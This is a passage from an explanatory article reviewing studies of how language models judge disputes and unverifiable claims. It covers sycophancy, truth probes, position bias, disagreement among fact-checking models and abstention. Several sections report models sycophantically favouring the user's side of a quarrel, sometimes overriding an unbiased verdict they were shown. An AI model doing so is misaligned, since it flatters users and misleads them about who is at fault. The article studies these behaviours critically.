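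The simplest remedy is to tell the model to disregard which side is the user's. Christian and Mazor tried three instructions: not to be sycophantic, to ignore the fact that one party was the user, and to estimate what it would have answered without knowing this. Qwen's advantage for the user stayed above 11 under all three. The last two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's advantage to between 2.5 and 6.6. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 favoured the other party, with an advantage of −5.9 for the user.

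A model that tries to follow these instructions still has the label in its input, so it has to estimate how much the label affects its answer and correct for that effect. GPT-4.1 seems to have corrected too much in one case and too little in the others.

The model can send the dispute to a fresh copy of itself, with "my side" and "their side" replaced by names such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Christian and Mazor call this *self-blinding*. The copy cannot favour the user, because nothing in its prompt shows which person is the user. The model reads the copy's verdict and then answers the user.

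The models rarely used the copy without help, and when they did, they often left out information that it needed. The researchers therefore put a properly anonymised request and the copy's verdict into the conversation. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 79 per cent of the time and Qwen 85 per cent. Christian and Mazor describe the remaining bias towards the user as much smaller than under any of the instructions alone, though still statistically significant.

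Some bias remained because the models followed the copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user. GPT-4.1 followed favourable verdicts 83 per cent of the time and unfavourable ones 76 per cent of the time. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had an unbiased verdict and overrode it. But the models had also read the labelled accounts. If they combined their own biased impression with the copy's verdict, they would reject unfavourable verdicts more often without any intention to please the user.

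An application could avoid these problems by anonymising the dispute automatically and showing the user the copy's verdict directly. But this would remove only the influence of the label. The copy's verdict might still favour the account that came first or the one with more familiar wording. Anonymising also cannot recover anything the user left out. If Nadia describes the whole quarrel herself, changing her name to Person D does not give the model Owen's side.

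### How a verdict affects the person who asked

Nadia may use the model's answer to decide whether to apologise. The *Science* study tested this kind of influence in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

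The table shows how ratings on seven-point scales differed between people who received approval and people who received disapproval. The measure of willingness to repair the relationship combined apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
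| Imagined dispute, reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined disputes, and 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one. People rated approving replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again after reading one. They trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

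These differences do not show how much approval alone changed people's minds, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. In the live chat, according to the preprint, they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user described. The second chatbot's criticism may have caused some of the difference.

A lower willingness to apologise isn't always harmful either. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, and nobody established who was at fault, so some of the people who decided not to apologise may have been right. It is still worrying that a verdict chosen before people had typed anything could change how right they felt by a full point. Fewer than 10 per cent of the approving chatbot's replies also encouraged people to consider the other person's perspective.

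Naveed and Fain did include a model without special instructions, but their 200 participants discussed policy questions rather than personal conflicts, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People rated the model instructed to judge claims on their merits as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one. Telling the model to agree more did not significantly improve its ratings, perhaps because the ordinary model was already quite agreeable. The instructions did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions.

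Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. So if a model declines to say who was right, Nadia may still think it took her side unless it tells her plainly that it has only her account.

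## What models encode about claims they cannot place

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented the places Staakess and Marbate, so a model that answers "false" when asked whether the city of Staakess is in Marbate can only be guessing. If the question were about a real but obscure village, the model might have learned something that contradicts the statement, and the answer alone would not show whether it was guessing.

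Information against one of two contradictory claims gives a model a reason to choose the other, but a model with no information about either has no such reason. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for a signal that separates "false" from "no information".

### Reading truth from activations

As a model reads a statement, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

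score = θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + … + θ_d h_d + β,

where the h's are the activations, the θ's are the weights and β is a constant. Researchers fit the weights to statements they have labelled, so that true statements score above zero and false ones below it. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along it a statement lies.

In 2024, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark subtracted a language model's average activations on false statements from its average activations on true ones, which gave a direction that separates the two. The same year, Lennart Bürger and colleagues argued that models represent truth along more than one direction, and built a probe that also tracks whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

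A probe can score well by detecting something that only correlates with truth. If the true statements in its training set mostly mention famous cities and the false ones mostly mention obscure ones, it can succeed by detecting fame. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a small model that develops a truth direction because true statements in its training text tend to appear alongside other true statements. A direction that forms this way may likewise reflect which statements a claim usually appears with, rather than whether the claim is true.

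A probe trained only on true and false statements can also score an unknown statement as though it were true. Suppose a model has two activations, and true statements cluster around (1, 0) and false ones around (−1, 0). Subtracting the false average from the true average gives the probe weights of 2 and 0. An invented statement at (0.9, 3) then scores 1.8, close to the typical true statement's score of 2, although it lies far from both clusters. The second activation has zero weight because it didn't help separate true statements from false ones in the training data.

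The probe's training doesn't determine where an unknown statement will fall, but the probe still puts it on one side or the other unless its score is exactly zero. Converting the score to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−score)) does not help, since it gives this statement an 86 per cent chance of being true. Even a probability of 50 per cent is ambiguous. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, it could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe works badly on statements of that kind.

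### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that can also label a claim "neither" when the model's probabilities for the claim and its denial each fall below a threshold. If both thresholds are 0.8 and the model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its denial 0.4, the probe labels the claim "neither".

One study tested 16 open models, each with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three datasets of statements about city locations, drug uses and word meanings. Of the roughly 22,700 statements, 6,252 concern invented things, such as "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging".

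Most earlier probes read only the last token of a statement. But in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until the word "Latvia", and the signal may fade before the full stop. The new probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), searches all the tokens for it:

1. Treat each statement as a bag of tokens. To build a detector of truth, fit a linear classifier that gives a high score to at least some tokens in each true statement and a low score to every token in the others.
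2. In the true statements, keep only the tokens that score above a chosen cutoff and belong to the part that makes the statement true or false, such as "Latvia". Relabel every other token as negative.
3. Fit an ordinary linear classifier to the relabelled tokens.
4. Repeat the process to build a detector of falsehood and a detector of "neither".
5. Rescale the three scores to z₁, z₂ and z₃, and turn them into probabilities with p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃)).

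If a statement has rescaled scores of 0.2 for true, 0.1 for false and 2 for neither, the probabilities are 13, 11 and 76 per cent. The statement can score low for both truth and falsehood, which is impossible when one score is the negative of the other.

The last part of the method, *conformal prediction*, uses more labelled statements to decide which of the probe's answers to keep. It returns a set of labels that has at least a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, of containing the right one. A set with one label indicates confidence, a set with several indicates doubt, and an empty set means the statement is too unusual to classify.

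Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added conformal prediction to three older kinds of probe, and counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one of the labels "true" and "false" remained. These probes still often classified invented statements confidently as true or false. A doubtful zone between true and false doesn't include statements that the probe places far to one side, such as the one at (0.9, 3). The older probes also did worse on subjects they had not been trained on, and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly.

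An ordinary three-way classifier that used only the last token performed about as well there as sAwMIL. This suggests that much of the improvement came from training the probe on examples of "neither". sAwMIL helped mainly when the probe was applied to whole statements or to a new subject.

The study also concludes that models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposites. A measure called effective rank would be 1 if the detectors of truth and falsehood lay along one line, and 2 if they were fully independent. For sAwMIL, it was 1.93.

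Some of this independence may come from the method. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), so that truth and falsehood are exact opposites. The truth and falsehood detectors each have to separate one kind of statement from the other two, including the invented ones. If researchers find the detectors' directions by subtracting averages, the cosine similarity between them is −0.8 instead of −1.

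### Invented towns and Bikini Bottom

The detector of "neither" might respond to unfamiliar names instead of missing information. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies et al., 2025) adds statements about well-known fiction, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Models have probably read about Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, but the statement is not true of the real world.

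In a later version of the study, Dies and colleagues measured familiarity by the average probability that a model gave to the key words in a statement. For Llama-3.3-70B, this was 0.248 for true statements about cities, 0.240 for false ones, 0.182 for fictional ones and 0.021 for invented ones. Familiarity measured this way therefore easily separates real places from invented ones but barely distinguishes true statements from false ones.

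This leaves open what Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's detector found. In all three of their datasets, the statements labelled "neither" used invented words, so a detector of strange words could succeed on every subject. A model may also have no information about a statement with no strange words, such as "Mrs Patel locked the shed on Thursday". They acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against more natural examples of things a model does not know.

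Dies and colleagues then tested how many true statements are still judged true when unknown or fictional statements also count as true. In the probe test, they retrained sAwMIL with the invented statements labelled as true and counted how many true statements the probe stopped classifying as true. They repeated this with the fictional statements, and with random numbers that had the same average and spread as real activations.

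Each prompt in the prompting test contained 100 invented or fictional statements, followed by a question about a true statement. The model could answer that the statement was true, false or neither. The table shows the percentage of all true test statements for which the model's answer changed from "true" to another answer.

| Test | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 16 models, invented statements | 2.1 | 4.5 | 32.7 |
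| Probe, 16 models, fictional statements | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Probe, 21 models, invented statements | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Probe, 21 models, fictional statements | 2.1 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Probe, 21 models, random numbers | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Prompting, 16 models, invented statements | 36.3 | 27.1 | 21.4 |
| Prompting, 16 models, fictional statements | 26.1 | 24.6 | 18.4 |

The version with 16 models concluded that unfamiliar content destabilises a model's judgements most. The version with 21 models supports this conclusion much less for probes. Invented statements caused fewer changes than fictional ones for cities, about the same number for words, and no more than random numbers did for drugs. The five extra models cannot explain the fall from 32.7 to 4.1 per cent, because the number of changed judgements also fell, from 3,233 to 522. The earlier result must have depended on something in the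 data or the training of the probe.

The probe test also provides little evidence about how stable a model's beliefs are, because retraining a probe moves the boundary researchers draw through the activations without changing the model or its activations.

Prompting does test the model's own answers, and it shows a clearer difference between invented and fictional statements. Among the city statements that the models accepted without any preceding text, they changed their answers on 59 per cent after the invented statements and 43 per cent after the fictional ones. Putting any long list before the question could cause many of these changes, so the later version tried lists of 20 and 50 statements and added a list of true statements for comparison. The order of the conditions stayed largely the same.

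Familiarity therefore seems to affect how easily a prompt can change a model's judgment, at least in these older open models. But Dies and colleagues counted "false" and "neither" together as "not true", so their totals do not distinguish a model that became cautious and moved to "neither" from one that mistakenly moved to "false".

The statements whose judgements changed were often ones the model had probably encoded poorly to begin with. In the later version, recurring examples included places that share a name, such as Lima in Ohio, and rare words such as "rooftree". Claude Sonnet 4 described these groups of statements, so the themes are only possible explanations for the changes.

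### Moore's paradox

Even if a model encodes its lack of information, it still has to connect this to what it asserts. The philosopher G. E. Moore illustrated the connection between belief and assertion in 1942 with sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. It is absurd to assert because the speaker implies a belief that it is raining and then denies having that belief.

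Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families understand this. The experiment was about an imaginary speaker called Robin and did not compare the models' assertions with their own beliefs. Ren and colleagues' honesty test, which compared a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure, comes closer to doing that.

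The models judged 200 sentences of the form "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Like people, they generally found these less sensible than "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" and more sensible than "The side gate is closed, but it isn't". When the speaker, Robin, was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of the "I don't believe that" sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of the "that's okay" sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. The models therefore responded to whether Robin was vouching for the claim, as well as to the wording.

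Zheng and colleagues next described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had and what she believed. They asked the models how likely she was to say each of four things: that the gate is closed, that it is not closed, that she does not know, or Moore's kind of sentence. In one situation the gate was closed, but Robin had no evidence about it and no belief. No model rated it feasible for her to say that the gate was closed. One would want a model with no information to show the same restraint, but the experiment did not test whether these models would.

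The researchers also asked the question in reverse. Given that Robin had said Moore's kind of sentence, which situations could she have been in? A listener who reasons about speakers should work this out from what a speaker would say:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

If a model judges that Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, it should rule that situation out when she does say it. The models often failed to do this. In one case, Robin had evidence that a skywalk was safe but believed that it was not. Most models expected her to say that it was unsafe and ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when asked what could have led her to say that sentence, the same models considered this situation possible.

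Without reasoning, model families accepted between 2 and 34 per cent of the situations they should have ruled out. With reasoning, they accepted between 27 and 58 per cent. There were only 12 situations, so different answers on one or two would change these rates a lot.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about Moore's paradox instead of working out what the speaker believes. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that such reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, but the mismatch between the models' results on the two tasks does not depend on it. A model can apply a rule about belief and assertion when asked what someone would say, and fail to use it when asked what that person's words imply.

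### Does the model use what a probe detects?

The same gap could exist between a signal in a model's activations and its choice between two claims. The inference from one to the other has three steps:

1. A probe can tell from a model's activations that the model has no information about a claim.
2. The activations therefore contain this fact.
3. The model therefore uses it when deciding between the claim and its rival.

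The step from 1 to 2 fails if the probe is detecting strange names instead. Even if the probe works perfectly, 3 does not follow from 2, because later parts of the model may not use the information in the activations. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a witness's name begins with S, but this would not show that the model chose between witnesses by their initials.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's results hint that models may encode a signal for "neither" that doesn't reach their answers. When asked directly whether statements were true, false or neither, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, said "false" too often. But the comparison with the probe is unequal, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples and the models received none.

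A better test changes the signal and watches what happens to the output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this for truth. They took the activations h of the last token before the answer, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted them along the probe's truth direction θ:

new h = h ± αθ,

where α sets the size of the shift. They then compared the change in the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", with the change for a random ending of the same length. If C₊ and C₋ are the changes for the correct ending after a shift in each direction, and R₊ and R₋ are those for the random one, the effect specific to the correct ending is

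(C₊ − C₋) − (R₊ − R₋).

Subtracting the second bracket removes any disturbance that affects all endings alike. Across the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the average size of the effect was 0.44 standard deviations for sAwMIL, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' probe and 0.16 for Marks and Tegmark's. These figures leave out the sign of the effect, so on their own they do not show that pushing towards truth made the correct ending more likely.

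The direction found by Bürger and colleagues' probe affected the output almost as much as sAwMIL's, although it was a much less reliable guide to truth on new subjects. A direction can therefore affect what a model writes without measuring truth well. To show that a model uses a signal of missing information, researchers would need both a detector that works on ordinary claims and evidence that changing the signal changes the model's choice.

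For unverifiable claims, the experiment could use pairs of contradictory accounts in everyday words, such as two neighbours' statements about who locked a shed. Researchers would find the direction for "neither" using other material, then weaken it as the model read the accounts. If the model uses this direction, weakening it should make the model more likely to pick a side, and strengthening it on questions the model can answer should make the model more likely to say that it doesn't know. Shifts of the same size in random directions should have neither effect. Removing weights, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad did for sycophancy, could be a second check.

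In their main steering test, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered models along the direction for truth rather than the one for "neither", and they used statements with known answers. Dies and colleagues retrained probes and changed prompts but did not alter the models' activations, and Zheng and colleagues studied only the models' answers. None of these experiments shows that a signal of missing information affects how a model chooses between two contradictory claims.

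A developer could still use such a signal without knowing whether the model does. An application could run the probe alongside the model and warn the user whenever the probe classified both accounts as "neither". The warning would be reliable only if the probe could recognise missing information about sheds and neighbours as well as it does for Staakess.

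## Forced choices, order effects and withholding judgement

After a school fair, Priya writes that Martin took the cash box home, and Martin writes that Priya did. The treasurer pastes both messages into a language model and asks for one name. The messages are equally short and plausible, and the model knows nothing about either person. If one of them has the box, Poisson's formula gives each a probability of one half.

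Over many disputes like this, every rule for choosing does as well as a coin toss. A model that always believes the first message, for example, will be right half the time. But the treasurer will probably take its answer for a judgement of the evidence, when it only shows which message she pasted first. When there is some evidence, the rule can also lead the model to the wrong answer, because the order may outweigh the evidence.

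### The swap test

*Position bias* is choosing an option because of where it appears in the prompt. The treasurer can check for it by swapping the two messages and seeing whether the model still picks whichever message comes first. However, a model that chose at random would pick the first message both times in a quarter of tests.

A model's overall preference for the first account can hide how often the order matters. Suppose a model judges 100 disputes twice, once with the accounts in each order. It picks the same person's account both times in 60 disputes, whichever account comes first in 25 and whichever comes second in 15. The order changed its verdict in 40 of the 100 disputes, yet it chose the first account in 110 of 200 answers, or 55 per cent, which looks like only a slight bias.

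Averaging over both orders removes position bias if coming first helps each account by the same amount. Let e be everything else that makes the model believe Priya, measured in log-odds, and let b be the advantage of coming first. Then

log-odds of believing Priya = e + b when her message comes first,

log-odds of believing Priya = e − b when it comes second,

and the average is e. If b is 1 and e is 0, the model believes Priya 73 per cent of the time when she comes first and 27 per cent when she comes second. The average is 50 per cent, which the treasurer knew before she asked.

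Averaging is more useful when some evidence influences the model's choice. If e is 0.5, the model chooses Priya's claim 82 per cent of the time when it comes first and 38 per cent when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives 62 per cent. But e also includes anything else that influences the model, such as more predictable wording, and averaging doesn't remove these influences. Christian and Mazor's anonymised copy removes a different influence, the label showing which side is the user's.

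### Asking the same question fifty times

A model's answer can also change when the prompt stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare two answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of a model's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict. For 28 per cent of the tasks, more than 20 per cent differed. If a model chooses one answer 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, two runs will disagree 32 per cent of the time.

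Making the models' sampling as predictable as possible reduced the rate to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. When Yagubyan rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

GPT-4o-mini preferred response A on 21 of the 29 tasks (72 per cent), which Yagubyan interprets as a bias towards the first position. GPT-4.1-mini preferred it on 17 (59 per cent), which could easily be chance. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote every response A, so it may have been favouring its own writing. Yagubyan also describes the order as random across trials, but analyses the results as if response A came first. If the order was random, a preference for response A is not a preference for a position. Reporting the verdicts separately for each order would have settled this.

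The models also scored each answer separately out of 10. The average gap between the two scores was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet the models usually named a winner when they could have called a tie. Yagubyan concludes that asking for a winner exaggerates small differences. That may be right, but both answers averaged more than 9, so the scale left little room for a real difference to show.

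Yagubyan recommends repeating the question and taking a majority vote. On average, 11 repetitions were enough to match the majority from 50 runs 95 per cent of the time. But a majority vote only identifies the model's usual answer, not whether that answer is right. Repeating the question without swapping the order of the accounts also makes a biased answer look more certain. If the order makes a model believe the first account 70 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 runs in the same order will believe it 92 per cent of the time.

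### Finding a flaw in one order and missing it in the other

Larger and newer models still depend on order, even when the text they are given contains the answer. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one serious flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival or letting a model train on the test data. The typical edit changed only 2 per cent of the text. They showed models 1,858 pairs, each in both orders, and asked which version was sounder.

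Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66 per cent of individual answers, but in both orders for only 43 per cent of pairs. Its choice changed with the order in 47 per cent of pairs, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model was right in only one order, the sound design usually came first in that order.

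To check whether correct choices made in only one order were lucky guesses, Ebadian and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, read the reasoning behind each one. In 85.5 per cent of 8,781 cases, the reasoning identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. So the models could usually work out what was wrong, but still chose the flawed design when the order changed.

This does not prove that noticing the flaw caused the correct choice. The two designs differed in little besides the flaw, so a model that already leaned towards the first design could justify its choice by criticising that difference. For example, one model called leaving failed runs out of the results a red flag, then praised the same feature when the order was reversed. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation for the order effect, but they suggest that reading the flawed design first may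 distort how the model judges the sound one.

Even when models were right in both orders, several were less confident and reasoned for longer when the sound design came second. Telling the models that one design contained a flaw helped, as did naming the type of flaw. Having a model score each design on its own removes the order effect completely, but the model can no longer see where the two texts differ, and every model's accuracy fell by between 4 and 19 percentage points.

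Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose models scored highest. The researchers removed pairs that a group of models had found easy, and they estimate from a human review that about 14 per cent of the pairs are ambiguous or wrong. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how well models would do on ordinary research proposals.

The results suggest that a user could apply the swap test and ignore every verdict that changed with the order, which would leave fewer but more accurate answers. Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders for about 53 per cent of pairs, and it was right on about 81 per cent of those, compared with 66 per cent across all its answers. This works because each pair contained a real flaw. The messages about the cash box contain no flaw to find, so a consistent answer there might only mean that the model is biased towards one of the names.

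### People who hear one side first

People may also favour whoever speaks first, though an experiment provides only weak evidence for this. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one written debate between two language models about who was responsible for a theft or disappearance in a detective story, then choose a side. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the side with the correct suspect spoke first, and 41 per cent of the time when it spoke second.

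Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, because the correct side spoke first in half of the stories. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order in each was fixed. Among the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72 and 66 per cent for the two stories in which the correct side spoke first, and 51 and 29 per cent for the other two, which may have been harder to solve.

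Six language models judged the same debates, and their results don't fit that explanation well. In the debates without added rhetoric, 5 of 12 verdicts were right when the correct side spoke first, and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. But a story that is easy for a language model could still be hard for a person. Swapping the speakers within each story would have separated the effect of speaking order from the effect of the story's difficulty.

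The experiment's main purpose was to test rhetoric. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, fallacies or repeated appeals to that side's opening facts. This moved people's judgements 8.6 percentage points towards that side. The researchers had kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one language model, so typical jargon would probably have less effect.

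### When five models check the same claim

The treasurer may get different names by asking several models about the cash box. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, measured this kind of disagreement on claims people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking company whose chief executive is Jordanov. Lenz could benefit from showing that a single chatbot is unreliable, but it has published the verdicts for every claim.

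The five models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, and all could search the web. Each labelled every claim True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False, and 997 claims received five usable verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on the claims where Fable 5 gave no valid answer.

The models failed to reach consensus on 63 per cent of the claims, but the study counted consensus only when all five chose the same label. Even if each model independently chose the most common label 82 per cent of the time, all five would agree on only 37 per cent of claims. The table shows how far apart the two most distant verdicts were.

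| Widest gap between verdicts | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|
| None, all five agreed | 37 |
| One label, such as True and Mostly True | 40 |
| Two labels, such as True and Mixed | 12 |
| Three labels, such as True and Mostly False | 8 |
| Four labels, True and False | 3 |

So most of the disagreement was about degree, and outright contradictions were rare.

Jordanov and colleagues summarise the agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*,

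α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Here D_o is the disagreement among the verdicts, with wider gaps counting for more, and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone assigned the same verdicts to the claims at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models scored 0.77, so they disagreed 23 per cent as much as random verdicts would. Krippendorff says researchers can rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, and should draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

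Alpha measures only agreement, so five models that find the same mistaken web page may agree perfectly on a wrong verdict. Nobody established the right answers, but if only one label can be right for each claim, at least 23 per cent of the individual verdicts were wrong. That minimum assumes the most common label was always correct. Some of these errors would be trivial, since reasonable people can differ over whether a claim is True or Mostly True. Each model also judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreement may be the random variation that Yagubyan found within a single model.

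### The missing "cannot tell" option

The models in this comparison could not answer that they were unable to judge a claim. "Mixed" meant that a claim had both accurate and inaccurate parts, so it did not fit a claim for which a model had found no evidence. Jordanov and colleagues left out an option to withhold judgement because models differ in how readily they would use it, and because a refusal gives no result to someone checking a claim. But it is useful for someone about to repeat a claim to learn that it cannot be checked.

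The models could express doubt only through a confidence score from 1 to 10. Gemini gave 24 claims a score of 1, but still labelled 18 of them True and 6 False. Anyone who saw only the labels would not have known that the model was unsure.

It is hard to say how much the missing option affected the results. On 149 claims, at least one model reported a confidence of 6 or lower, and 54 per cent of these claims had verdicts two or more labels apart. Excluding these 149 claims lowers the overall share with such gaps only from 23 to 18 per cent, which suggests that most of the wide disagreement would have remained if unsure models had been able to withhold a verdict. However, a model that would have chosen "cannot tell" might report a confidence of 8 when forced to choose. The models also used the confidence scale differently (alpha was only 0.44).

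Adding the option to withhold judgement could even increase the measured disagreement, because a model that withholds judgement counts as disagreeing with one that answers "True". The effect would probably be larger for disputes like the one over the cash box, because Lenz rewords the claims it receives so that they are reasonably verifiable, whereas a web search can't show who took a cash box home.

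### When is an answer worth giving?

*Abstention* means declining to choose and saying that the question cannot be settled. Whether a model should abstain depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on the evidence. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. If an account has a probability p of being true, naming it has an expected score of

p − c(1 − p),

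which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

In the dispute about when a meeting ended, the better witness's time had a probability of 0.73. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 0.5 and the model should name that time. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the threshold is 0.75 and the model should abstain. Wrongly telling the treasurer that Martin has the money could do lasting damage, so a model should need much better evidence to name him than to say when a meeting ended.

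If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, the threshold for answering is zero, and a model gets its highest expected score by never abstaining. A model trained to do well on such tests will probably guess about the cash box too.

TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect score for truthfulness. A fair test needs some disputes in which the evidence favours one side and some in which it doesn't, and a good model would abstain much more often on the second kind. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern when judging single statements, a simpler test than a dispute.

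### Three ways to decline

The treasurer's model could say that it doesn't know who has the box. This reply is short, hard to misread as an accusation, and correct when the model has only two bare assertions. But it leaves out the reason, so the treasurer may not be able to tell whether the answer is available elsewhere, such as in a sign-out sheet, or whether only Priya and Martin know it.

The model could instead say that the sources disagree and describe how. That answer is true whoever has the box, and it shows the treasurer what she would need to find out next. It works less well when one account has stronger evidence behind it. If the caretaker saw Martin carry the box to his car, "Priya and Martin give different accounts" is still true, but it leaves out the most important evidence, and a reader could easily conclude that both accounts are equally credible.

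A stated probability shows which way the evidence points and how strongly. If the caretaker's report makes Martin 85 per cent likely to have the box, the treasurer can decide whether that is enough to ring him. But the number may suggest more precision than the model has. A probability of 50 per cent could also mean either that strong evidence on each side cancels out or that there is no evidence. If there is none, a single witness could change the treasurer's mind, but if there is strong evidence on both sides, several more reports might not.

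These replies are compatible. A model can say that Priya and Martin contradict each other, that nothing in their messages favours either, and that a sign-out sheet would help. If it also has the caretaker's report, it can say that Martin probably has the box and explain why. Hedging is informative only if the model hedges less when the evidence is better. A model that gives the same cautious reply in both cases avoids error, but the treasurer learns nothing from its caution.

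### Measuring whether an answer acknowledges a conflict

*ConflictScore* proposes a way to check whether an answer acknowledges disagreement among its sources. The method works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with each source document, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it.
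3. A claim is *conflicted* if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

The simpler of the two scores is the share of claims that are conflicted. The other measures how one-sided the conflict is. If D⁺ documents support a claim and D⁻ contradict it, the claim scores

D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻),

and the researchers average this over all the claims. Lower is better for both scores.

If a model answers "Martin took the cash box", Priya's message supports the claim and Martin's contradicts it, so the claim is conflicted and scores 1/2. If the model answers "Priya and Martin each say that the other took the cash box", each message supports part of the claim, and the claim should score zero.

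In a test on 2,293 claims, Gemini 3.5 Flash was about 93 per cent accurate at labelling whether the documents for each claim conflicted. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 of them to mistakes in the answer key.

They then had three models write short reports on 100 topics, using web pages that contradicted one another. With no guidance, between 51 and 54 per cent of the claims in the reports were conflicted. Telling the models to be cautious and acknowledge disagreement barely helped, with rates of 50 to 52 per cent. Detailed rules about hedging and naming sources gave rates of 50 to 56 per cent, and one model, Qwen3-32B, did worse with them than with no guidance.

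This doesn't necessarily mean that the models ignored the instructions, because the score can penalise an answer for describing a dispute accurately. Suppose a report says, "Priya blames Martin. Martin blames Priya." A reader would call this balanced, but the method may split it into two claims and label each as contradicted by the other person's message, so both count as conflicted. The researchers suggest that their detailed rules encouraged this kind of sentence.

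### Does pointing out the conflict help?

The researchers also used the conflicts to correct answers. Four models answered the two-option version of TruthfulQA using ten web pages. When the method found a conflict, the researchers showed it to the model and had it answer again. As a control, they prompted the models to pay attention to the evidence without showing them any conflicts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

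| Model | Web pages only | Control prompt | Conflicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |

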